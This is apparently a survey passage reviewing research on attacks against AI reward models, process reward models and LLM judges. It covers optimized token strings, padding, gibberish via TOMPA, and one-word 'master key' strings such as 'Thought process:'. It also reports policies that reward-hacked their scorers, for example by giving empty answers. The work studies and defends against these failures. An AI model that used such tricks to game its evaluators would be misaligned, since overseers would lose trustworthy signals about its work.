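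The nearest attack on an agent's choice among options targets its choice of tools, the external programs it can call. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) plants a tool in the agent's library, with a name and description written to get it shortlisted and then chosen over legitimate tools. A web attacker faces a similar pair of tasks with an agent that searches over possible actions, because the agent's policy must propose the bad action before the value function can score it highly. In tool selection, however, a language model makes the final choice directly, without a value function or a search.

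Tests of models that judge agents after they finish also suggest that a scorer like Koh and colleagues' would be easy to mislead. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 records of web agents at work and rewrote the agents' stated reasoning, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one example, an agent booking a trip selects March 31 instead of March 30. When its reasoning is rewritten to claim that the site has confirmed the correct date, the judge changes its verdict from failure to success.

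With invented progress of this kind, GPT-4o accepted failed attempts 27 percentage points more often. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 18 points. For o4-mini, which relied more on the screenshots, the warning reduced the increase from 7.5 points to 3. These judges graded finished work and did not choose actions, and the false text was in the agent's reasoning instead of on the web page. Koh and colleagues' value function does not read the agent's reasoning, so this attack would not affect it.

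Some agents instead check a command before running it by having a model predict its result. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on 700 scripts designed to mislead them. The models often predicted the results incorrectly but were fairly resistant to instructions hidden in the scripts.

### Crafted prompts against guided text generation

There appears to be no published attack that uses a crafted prompt to mislead the scorer in token-level guided generation. The closest test concerns selection among longer candidates. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2025) tried to get harmful answers past the selection in language models that use Best-of-N or MCTS. Their method, RefDiv, evolves many variants of a harmful request and keeps those that make the model's candidate answers resemble one another and move toward openings that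 agree to help.

The attack leaves the scorer with no safe candidate to select. Suppose each of eight candidates independently has a 50% chance of being harmful. A perfect scorer then fails only when all eight are harmful, which happens about 0.4% of the time. If the prompt raises each candidate's chance to 90%, the same scorer fails about 43% of the time. RefDiv's success is therefore weak evidence about errors in the reward model, although it shows that selection can fail without them.

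Nahin and colleagues gave their attacker no direct access to the reward model because they considered an attack with that access trivial. It may not be trivial if the attacker writes only the prompt and so can't freely choose the text that the reward model scores. The prompt must make the policy write a harmful answer and make the reward model prefer that answer to the alternatives, and nobody seems to have measured how hard it is to do both.

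Researchers have tested token-level guidance as a defense against attacks on the policy. In *Saffron-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) forced a model's answer to begin with text that complies with a harmful request, then used a learned safety score to choose the following tokens. The attack succeeded in 89.7% of cases without the defense and 40.9% with it. Best-of-N with the same amount of computation lowered the rate to 58.2%. Keeping 64 partial answers at each step lowered the token-level method's rate further, to 33.6%. *Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) also steers generation with a safety reward model, but for models that read images.

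While designing their scorer, Qiu and colleagues found a weakness that an attacker might have used. The scorer rates every possible next token at once, but some tokens, such as many non-English ones, never appear in its training data. The team proved that training never adjusts one of the parameters that determine these tokens' scores, so the scores can be arbitrary. They exclude these tokens from the search and also restrict it to tokens with a reasonably high probability under the policy.

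These restrictions do not protect against familiar tokens in unfamiliar contexts. The scorer also learned to imitate Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, so it probably shares many of that model's mistakes. A prompt that makes the classifier accept harmful text might therefore mislead the token-level scorer too. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses guided generation to look for answers that a reward model scores incorrectly. However, its testers control the generation, which an attacker with only a prompt cannot do.

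## Process reward models for mathematics under attack

An attacker who can choose the text a scorer reads has a much easier task than one who can write only the prompt. Researchers have tested process reward models (PRMs) under this condition, mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied increasing pressure to three PRMs. They edited solutions in fixed ways, then optimized strings of tokens to raise the scores, and finally trained a language model on the scores alone. They tested the edits and token strings only on the scoring model, and the training involved no attacker. None of these tests attacked a PRM while it was guiding the generation of an answer.

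Two of the PRMs are versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They estimate the chance that a solution will reach the right answer, so they work much like value functions. The third, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B by Zhang and colleagues, judges whether each step is correct.

### Edited solutions

Tiwari and colleagues built a test set called PRM-BiasBench from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first error. GPT-4o edited the problems and solutions in eight ways. Four kinds of edit leave the mathematics unchanged, so they should not affect a good PRM's scores. The other four add an unsupported assumption to the solution, or change or remove the question without changing the solution. The table gives the average change in score.

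| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wordier steps | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| More concise steps | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The harmless edits barely changed the scores. The results for the harmful edits were mixed and don't fully support the paper's conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of checking reasoning. When the numbers in the question changed, the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85, even though the solution was as fluent as before.

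The paper's results for unrelated questions conflict. In its plots and text, Skywork's score most often falls by about 0.8 and the Qwen PRM's hardly changes. In the summary table, however, the Qwen PRM's score falls further than Skywork's. The table also gives Skywork's score an average change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so a drop of 0.8 should be rare. It is therefore unclear which model better detects when a solution answers the wrong question.

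Skywork's small drop in score for unsupported assumptions may not be a mistake. In the paper's example, a solution that computes a remainder adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. Skywork predicts whether the final answer will be correct, and the added assumption may not affect that answer.

### Last-step and minimum scoring

A PRM scores each step separately, so comparing whole solutions requires a rule for combining the step scores. Tiwari and colleagues use the last step's score for Skywork, whose final estimate takes the whole solution into account. For the Qwen PRM they use the lowest score, since one wrong step can invalidate a solution.

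Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and an attacker appends a suffix that the PRM scores at 0.95. The suffix raises the solution's score from 0.4 to 0.95 under last-step scoring but leaves it at 0.2 under minimum scoring. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a suffix cannot change the earlier scores. To raise the minimum, the attacker would have to rewrite the weak step or insert something before it.

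Multiplying the step scores also blocks this attack, because another factor of at most 1 cannot raise the product. For Skywork, the change might make little difference to accuracy in ordinary use. When Zhang and colleagues used Skywork-7B to choose among eight answers to Chinese mathematics problems, average accuracy was 80.6% with last-step scoring and 80.2% with the product. Adding the scores is riskier because it rewards extra steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a policy trained on summed scores that learned to write only high-scoring "thinking" steps and never solve the problem.

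### Tokens optimized to raise the score

With white-box access, an attacker can search for one string of tokens that raises the scores of many flawed solutions. Tiwari and colleagues maximize

average score with the string added − λ · H

where H is the string's total entropy and λ sets how much the entropy counts.

The entropy term forces the search to end with real tokens. A gradient-based optimizer makes small adjustments to numbers, but tokens are discrete, so the team gives each position in the string a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a blend of several tokens, which cannot be entered as text.

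The entropy at one position is −Σ p ln p, where p is each token's probability. It is 0.69 for an even split between two tokens, 0.06 for a 99-to-1 split, and zero when one token has all the probability. Over 1,000 optimization steps, the team raised λ from 0.0001 to 0.1, so the search could blend tokens early but had to settle on single tokens later. In a separate experiment without the single-token constraint, one freely chosen vector substantially raised Skywork-1.5B's scores, whereas one real token added only 0.03 on new problems.

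The team optimized each string on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult US school mathematics competition, then tested it on eight flawed solutions to 2025 problems. They put the string after the solution for Skywork and between the question and the solution for the Qwen PRM. These are the average scores on the 2025 problems.

| PRM | No string | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
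|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen PRM | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The attack clearly works against Skywork-1.5B. The successful strings consist mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Skywork-7B's score rises by only about 0.06 with 100 tokens, and the Qwen PRM's score falls. The abstract's general statement that gradient-based attacks inflate the scores of invalid solutions is therefore well supported for only one of the three models.

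Eight solutions are also too few to measure small effects. Without any string, the Qwen PRM's average was 0.658 on the 2024 solutions and 0.287 on the 2025 ones, so these averages depend heavily on the choice of solutions. That choice could explain the changes for the other two models, but Skywork-1.5B's rise of 0.619 is too large to dismiss in this way.

The Qwen PRM's result also doesn't show that it would resist a better attack. The optimizer failed to raise the average score even on the eight solutions used for optimization, where its best 100-token string left the average at 0.437, compared with 0.658 with no string. Minimum scoring may make the search harder, because only the lowest-scoring step provides a gradient, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that raising one step's score pushes others down. The scoring rule can't explain Skywork-7B's resistance, though, since both Skywork models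 use last-step scoring. The team attributes the difference between those two models to size.

The team also changed the strings slightly to see whether the scores stayed high. For Skywork-1.5B, the volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large around the 100-token string as around random tokens, so the attack does not depend on one exact string. But the volume was even larger for the Qwen PRM, around a string that did not raise its scores on new problems, so this measure does not indicate whether an attack works.

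### A policy trained on the scores

Training a policy on a PRM's scores can expose the PRM's weaknesses even when no one is looking for them. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's scores as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

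With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

The low accuracy alone is not strong evidence that the PRMs misled the policy, because AIME problems may be too hard for a model of this size. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide a better comparison in *VeriGate*. They trained the same policy on easier problems, once with a reward for correct final answers and once with the product of the Qwen PRM's step scores as the reward. The policy solved no AIME problems in either case. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it solved 71.1% after training on correct answers but only 31.2% after training on the PRM's scores. On MATH-500, a harder set, the figures were 39.8% and 14.2%.

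The effect depends on both the policy and the PRM. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two rewards led to almost the same GSM8K accuracy, 92.3% and 92.0%. When Agrawal and colleagues used Math-Shepherd, a weaker PRM, the trained policy still solved 36.2% of MATH-500.

Tiwari and colleagues tested how much Skywork had rewarded style by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average Skywork score of the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain.

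The team calls the rest of the gain the content component, but it may not reflect better reasoning. Rewording preserves other features, such as the number and order of steps, and the policy may have learned to exploit those too. The result also shows that the earlier editing test revealed little. Rewording ordinary solutions had changed Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average, although that test used the 7B model and this one used the 1.5B model.

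**The Qwen PRM and the empty answer.** The policy trained on the Qwen PRM's scores ended up answering every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no mathematical error, so a high score is reasonable from a model that looks for wrong steps. The mistake was using that score as the whole reward, since minimum scoring gives no credit for progress and a solution with no mathematics has nothing to penalize.

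In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a policy collapse to similar openings, but their scorer was clearly wrong. It was a language model that was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched.

### Resistance to one attack and weakness to another

The Qwen PRM resisted the optimized tokens, yet the policy trained on its scores reached the maximum reward within 100 steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, cites this case as evidence that a scorer's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its robustness during training. The two tests also search different kinds of text, because the token attack has to raise the score of a solution that already contains a mistake, whereas a policy in training can stop writing solutions altogether.

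Similar mismatches occur with language models that judge finished answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge that policies did not exploit in training, even though it often failed fixed tests. Policies did exploit a more accurate judge fine-tuned from it. In the paper's own experiments, the flaw with the judge's highest error rate was the first one the policy exploited in only six of 12 cases.

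How a PRM is trained also affects how well it resists exploitation. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two PRMs trained on the same solutions, one using human labels for the steps and the other using a language model's probabilities. When scores from the PRM trained on human labels were the only reward, training of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the other PRM, training finished without signs of exploitation, although a general-purpose model of the same size eventually exploited both PRMs.

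Agrawal and colleagues reduce the problem by using the PRM's step scores only when every sampled answer is wrong. When at least one is right, their method rewards correct final answers instead. Even with the crude product of step scores as the fallback, GSM8K accuracy recovered from 31.2% to 71.0%. The method requires problems with known answers, so it cannot protect a PRM that must judge solutions when the answer is unknown.

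### Padding a wrong solution

Lengthening existing steps hardly changed the scores in PRM-BiasBench, but adding whole steps can raise them. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) added redundant restatements and checks that left the final answer unchanged. The Qwen PRM's score rose by more than a tenth of its original value in 47.6% of cases. A score of 0.10 only has to rise above 0.11 to count, so many of these increases may have been small.

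Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, define an exploit more strictly. They start with a correct solution and count an edit as an exploit only if it makes the final answer wrong and raises the PRM's score. Their search is black-box, since it uses only the scores.

A search for the single best exploit tends to return many versions of the same trick. Quality-diversity search instead keeps an archive of different ones. The archive here is a grid of 25 cells, with five kinds of edit at five sizes each. The edits are:

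- a confident but unjustified conclusion
- extra verification steps around a wrong result
- formal mathematical language around a wrong result
- a nearby wrong number in place of the answer
- repetition of the wrong answer

For each solution, the search first tries one edit of each kind. It then picks an occupied cell at random, takes the best edit in it, and changes either its kind or its size. It applies the new edit to the original solution, confirms that the answer is now wrong, and scores the result with the PRM. The new edit enters its cell if the cell is empty or the edit raises the score more than the current occupant does. After 40 such attempts per solution, the search combines the results into one archive of the strongest edit found in each cell.

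The team attacked the Qwen PRM on 107 correct GSM8K solutions. When they averaged the step scores, they found 44 exploits in ten of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. When they used the minimum step score instead, they found one exploit. The 44 exploits came from 18 of the solutions, and the score rose by more than 0.1 in only four of those.

Nearly all of the effect comes from padding. Suppose a correct solution has four steps, each scored 0.8. The attacker changes the last step to a wrong answer, which the PRM scores at 0.3, and adds four fluent checks scored at 0.98. The average rises from 0.8 to about 0.83, while the minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.3. In general, adding m steps with an average score of u to k steps with an average score of r changes the average by

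m / (k + m) · (u − r)

so padding helps whenever the added steps score above the existing average. The checks do not even need to be deceptive. In a control experiment, filler text and restatements of the goal produced 47 exploits, while edits that corrupted the mathematics without padding it produced none.

Minimum scoring gave less protection on harder problems. On MATH-500, the search found 41 exploits with averaging and 19 with the minimum, though the largest increase was only 0.020 with the minimum, compared with 0.232. The minimum can still be exploited because an edit can replace the lowest-scoring step, even though adding a suffix can't raise the minimum.

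Results also varied between PRMs. The search found hundreds of exploits in a model from the RLHFlow project under both scoring rules, but with averaging, none of them raised its score by more than 0.005. Judged by the number of exploits alone, this model would look far more vulnerable than the Qwen PRM. The team excluded a Skywork PRM because their software could not read its scores and returned only zeros.

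### What archive coverage can certify

Shihab and Afrin distinguish three meanings of coverage: the share of cells that the search has tried, the share in which it found an exploit, and the share in which someone has proved a limit on how bad any remaining exploit can be. Only the third supports a safety guarantee, because a search that finds nothing in a cell may have missed an exploit, and training a PRM on one exploit may leave others in the same cell.

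Suppose a developer retrains the PRM and proves that no exploit in a fraction ρ of the cells can raise the score by more than ε. Let U be the largest possible increase in the other cells before retraining, and ζ the most that retraining could have made any of those cells worse. Then the average of the worst increases in each cell is at most

ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (U + ζ)

If 20 of 25 cells are repaired, with ε = 0.02, U = 0.30 and ζ = 0, the average is at most 0.076. The worst remaining exploit could still raise the score by 0.30, as before.

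A coverage percentage alone cannot limit the worst case, because the most dangerous cell may be left out. Shihab and Afrin show this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. After they repaired 96% of the cells, the worst remaining severity was still 62% of the original maximum. With one cell left to repair, it was 15%.

A worst-case guarantee needs a measure of distance between attacks. If every possible attack lies within distance r of one that the developer has tested, and the increase in score can change by at most L per unit of distance, then no attack can raise the score by more than

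ε + L · r

where ε is now the largest increase among the tested attacks. The difficulty is finding trustworthy values for L and r when the attacks are pieces of ordinary text. For the Qwen PRM, Shihab and Afrin estimated L at 0.46 and assumed that repair would bring ε down to 0.02. Testing 20 of the 25 cells still left r at 1, which gives a limit of 0.48, higher than any increase they had actually found. Testing all 25 brought r to zero and the limit to 0.02, but only for distances between cells. Two texts in the same cell can differ greatly, and the true L may be larger than any value seen in the tests. The team therefore presents these figures as illustrations, not guarantees.

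### Retraining a PRM on its failures

Shihab and Afrin also retrained the Qwen PRM on 20 exploits, then ran a new search against it on 54 GSM8K problems not used in the retraining. The search found exploits for eight of these problems before retraining and for between two and four after it, across three retraining runs. The largest increase in score fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half the original increase.

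The retrained PRM was better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities. Retraining on randomly found exploits worked at least as well as retraining on the archive's exploits, and trying all 25 cells in turn was slightly better at finding strong exploits than the quality-diversity search. The archive's remaining advantage is its record of which kinds of edit the team tested.

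The new search was adaptive, but it used the same five kinds of edit. All 20 exploits used in the retraining were of one kind, extra verification steps. The experiment therefore does not show whether the repair would hold against a different kind of attack, such as optimized tokens or a policy trained on the scores.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a second model to write errors that fool the PRM while the PRM learns to catch them, instead of relying on a fixed list of edits. Models that used the resulting PRM to solve problems were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the best alternative. That figure measures how useful the PRM is on ordinary problems, not whether a newly trained attacker could still fool it.

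## Meaningless text that reward models score highly

The token strings optimized against process reward models were added to real but flawed solutions. An attacker who can submit any text doesn't need a solution. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce meaningless text that leading reward models score above good answers. Their method, Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), attacks only the scoring model, not a system that uses it to generate text.

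### How TOMPA searches outside natural language

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model writes, and language models almost always write ordinary text. Adv-RM, an earlier attack that also trains a language model by reinforcement learning, therefore finds only fluent responses. TOMPA avoids this limit by placing a fixed substitution table between the attacker and the target reward model. The attacker writes a normal response as a list of token numbers, and the table replaces each number with another. The target's tokenizer turns the new list into text, which the reward model scores as an answer to the original prompt.

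The team tried two tables. One randomly shuffles a vocabulary that the attacker and target share, so "the" might always become "harbor". The other, called identity mapping, leaves the numbers unchanged, but the attacker and target have different vocabularies, so the same number might stand for "river" in the attacker's vocabulary and a fragment of computer code in the target's.

The attacker then learns through GRPO, the algorithm that Tiwari and colleagues used to train a policy on PRM scores. It writes eight responses to each prompt and receives the score of each one's translation as its reward, so it gradually learns which words translate into high-scoring nonsense. The team also removed the usual KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point.

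TOMPA needs only the target's scores, not its weights or gradients, but it needs 512 scores per training step, or roughly 770,000 over a run of 1,500 steps. Anyone running a copy of an open reward model can collect that many, whereas a chatbot's users normally never see a score.

### Gibberish against GPT-5's answers

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The team trained the attackers on 10,000 prompts from real conversations and tested them on 100 others, with eight responses to each.

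| Text scored | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, identity mapping | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| TOMPA, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% |

The low scores for random tokens show that the reward model doesn't overrate unfamiliar text in general. High-scoring gibberish is rare, and the attacker has to search for it.

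The attack also worked on a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B. In one example, a jumble of Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and programming terms scored 21.38, while GPT-5's answer scored 9.44. Against the Llama model, the identity-mapping attack produced mostly reserved tokens, which have no meaning in ordinary text, and fragments of words.

These scores depend heavily on length. The Llama model gave the identity-mapping sequences more than 30 points at their full 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 when they were cut to 1,792. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a failure in how the model scores long text. It may also reflect the attacker's training, which rewarded only the scores of complete responses, not those of shortened versions. Either way, a beam search that used this model to score partial text would probably have dropped these sequences early, since they scored poorly for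 most of their length.

The team trained its attackers separately for each target and reports no test of whether gibberish found against one reward model fools another. An attacker who could not query the target would depend on such transfer. Both models belong to the same Skywork series, so success against them is only weak evidence that the attack would work on other developers' reward models.

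### One-word answers that judges accept

Some language-model judges accept much simpler nonsense, even though their prompt includes the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem in a training run that collapsed, where the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding openings such as "Solution".

They then tested ten such triggers, which they call master keys, each as the entire response. The keys were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two longer openings such as "Thought process:", and the word for "solution" in four languages. The false-positive rate is the share of these responses that a judge marked correct. The table gives the average rate across all the keys and five question sets, and the highest rate for any one key on any one set.

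| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A verifier can have a low average acceptance rate for these keys and still have a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model trained for this kind of checking, rejected most keys but accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 87% of AIME problems.

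*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 survey of attacks on such judges, suggests that the judge tends to solve the question instead of assessing the response. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues partly supports this. Removing the question from the prompt reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete.

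Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably prevent the attacks. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Larger models were not consistently safer either. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to the keys.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this by training a judge on examples of empty openings. They had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labeled it incorrect. These sentences usually restate the task without solving it. The team added them to 160,000 ordinary examples to train Master-RM-7B, the last model in the table. None of the ten keys appeared in the added examples, so the model learned something more general than a list of forbidden answers. It also agreed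 with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did.

### Later tests on newer judges

Testing a fixed list of ten triggers reveals little about triggers that nobody thought of. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searched for new ones, starting with the tokens to which each judge model gave a high probability at the start of a solution. It extended the most likely sequences to as many as seven tokens and kept those that changed the judge's verdict from "no" to "yes".

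They tested six general-purpose judges, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 models, on four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of questions had at least one new string that fooled the judge. The attacker gets many attempts under this measure, since a collection could contain hundreds of strings. The median rate for a single string was 30.3%, but some simple strings did much better. For example, "Okay," made Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of empty answers, depending on the question set.

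The strings were less effective when Li and colleagues added them to a complete but wrong solution instead of submitting them alone. The average false-positive rate was then 58.1% for the specialized mathematics judge Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, and zero for Master-RM. When the strings were the whole response, Master-RM accepted at least one of them on only 2% to 10% of questions. However, the team had found these strings using other models, so this was not an adaptive attack on Master-RM.

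Unlike TOMPA's gibberish, some of these triggers have passed a transfer test. Strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also worked against a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. The share of bad responses that received at least a 4 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%. The two models are related, and the team tested no other target.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes another recent judge, from 2026, that judged 95.3% of ordinary responses correctly when it ran without rule-based checks. It still accepted 21.2% of the responses written to exploit its weaknesses.

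### Why a policy's low probabilities protect it

In guided generation, a text's high score matters only if that text comes up for scoring. An ordinary policy would almost never write TOMPA's sequences. The attacker can produce them only because the substitution table turns its fluent text into gibberish, and a normal chatbot has no such table.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured how improbable such text can be by searching for strings of up to 133 tokens that would score highly on the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. Llama 2 Chat assigned the best one a log-probability of −1,339.7, or about one chance in 10^582. Best-of-N with a million samples would have about one chance in 10^576 of including it. Many other strings might also score highly, but even 10^500 of them, each as improbable as this one, would have a combined probability of only 10^−82.

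Reweighting does not easily make such improbable text likely. TOMPA's best attack scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers on average. If a system reweighted whole responses with β = 1, that advantage would multiply the gibberish's odds by about 3 × 10^11, which would still leave a probability of 10^−582 negligible. Systems that consider only the policy's most likely tokens would usually exclude the gibberish.

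A KL penalty provides similar protection during training. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a policy that used their string in just 1% of its responses would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats (units of KL divergence based on natural logarithms), while its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, the policy could gain far more reward by producing the best of its normal responses more often.

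### When the protection fails

This protection can fail if very high scores are not improbable enough. Suppose training increases the share of responses that score at least t to 1/t. These responses add at least 1 to the average reward, however high t is. If the original policy produced them with probability P, the KL divergence is approximately

(1/t) · ln(1 / (t · P))

When t = 1,000, the divergence is about 0.99 if P falls exponentially, as e^−t, but only about 0.014 if P falls as 1/t³. In the second case, it approaches zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that when rewards have such a heavy tail, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors, the policy's responses may be no better than before. The reward models they tested showed little sign of heavy tails. Starling's scores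 for 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, although sampling can't rule out rare extremes.

Short triggers cause a more immediate problem because a policy may write them by chance. Suppose a policy gives an empty answer once in 10,000 responses. In a training run with 8,000 responses, it has about a 55% chance of giving at least one. If the judge accepts that answer and rejects the others in its group, GRPO makes empty answers more likely, so they appear and earn rewards more often. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that training on pass-or-fail rewards maximizes the chance of acceptance, whether or not the accepted answers are correct.

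Li and colleagues saw a policy learn to exploit its judge without being given any attack strings. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 responses. Across these runs and ten more on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. After the researchers retrained the judge on the triggers they had collected, no run reached 200 false positives. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge less but still got 96 to 191 false positives per run.

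A policy can learn to produce long gibberish during training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a judge that they had fine-tuned to recognize correct answers. After about 450 iterations, the rewards rose far above the level that GPT-4o's judgments supported. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or long meaningless text. The policy did not exploit the original judge, before fine-tuning, even though that judge accepted gibberish more often in fixed tests (20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the fine-tuned judge). Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the original judge's flaws. A third judge, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, resisted both the fixed tests and a full training run.

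A policy does not always learn to exploit reward errors it can reach. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small code model with tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the rate of rewarded wrong programs stayed flat. Those rewards came from hand-written tests, though, not a learned scorer.

An outsider may also supply the text directly. If a system ranks answers submitted by users, for example, the policy's probabilities offer no protection because the policy didn't write the answers. A prompt can also get the policy to write text that it would otherwise avoid. The survey of attacks on judges describes an attack that tells a model to insert emojis inside the words it writes. The emojis change how the judge's tokenizer splits those words, which makes harmful content harder to recognize. That attack targets a safety check, but the same approach might make it easier to get a policy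 to write text that a reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Worst-case measurements and practical threats

TOMPA's scores are best treated as worst-case measurements of the reward model, and even then they give only a lower bound on its largest error. They are also almost no help in estimating how often a chatbot would produce gibberish, because TOMPA deliberately removes the main obstacle to it. People can recognize such output at once, so a developer who reads samples would probably notice the failure. In some of Li and colleagues' tests, a trigger replaces the whole response, and they similarly describe these tests as a controlled worst case.

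The case for treating such inputs as practical threats is strongest in training, where the policy's probabilities change and a scorer may judge thousands of responses before anyone reads them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) notes that a policy can find a scorer's errors through repeated rewards alone, without access to the scorer's code. Filters for strange text prevent only some of these errors. When Li and colleagues removed all triggers with special symbols, role labels or words that state a verdict, Omni-Judge's false-positive rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also caused false positives.

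## Best-of-N and beam search when no one is attacking

Even without an attacker, a policy sometimes writes bad answers that a reward model overrates, and best-of-N becomes more likely to select one as N grows. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good response. Best-of-N returns a bad response whenever its N samples include at least one of these. The probability is 1 − 0.999^N, which is 1.6% at N = 16, 23% at N = 256 and 63% at N = 1,000. In Go, extra search can correct a bad estimate by reaching the end of the game, but drawing extra samples provides no new evidence about whether a score is right.

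The example assumes that the samples are independent, that a bad response always wins, and that every prompt has the same rate of bad responses. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If all the bad responses came from 1% of prompts, and made up 10% of the samples for those prompts, the average rate would still be one in 1,000. But the system would return a bad response at most 1% of the time, however large N became.

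Correct responses might also share the top score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that as N grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct responses among those with the highest possible score. If four correct responses have that score for every incorrect one, and the system breaks ties at random, it returns an incorrect response at most about 20% of the time.

### The divergence bound

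The KL divergence between Best-of-N's output and the original policy is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

with natural logarithms. To see why, rank all possible responses by score and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall at any percentile, whereas the best of N samples has the density N · u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the winner's average log u. That average is −1/N, which gives the formula. Its value is 1.8 nats at N = 16, 4.5 at N = 256 and 5.9 at N = 1,000.

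This formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy has two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N grows. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that N samples rarely contain a repeat, as is usual for long text.

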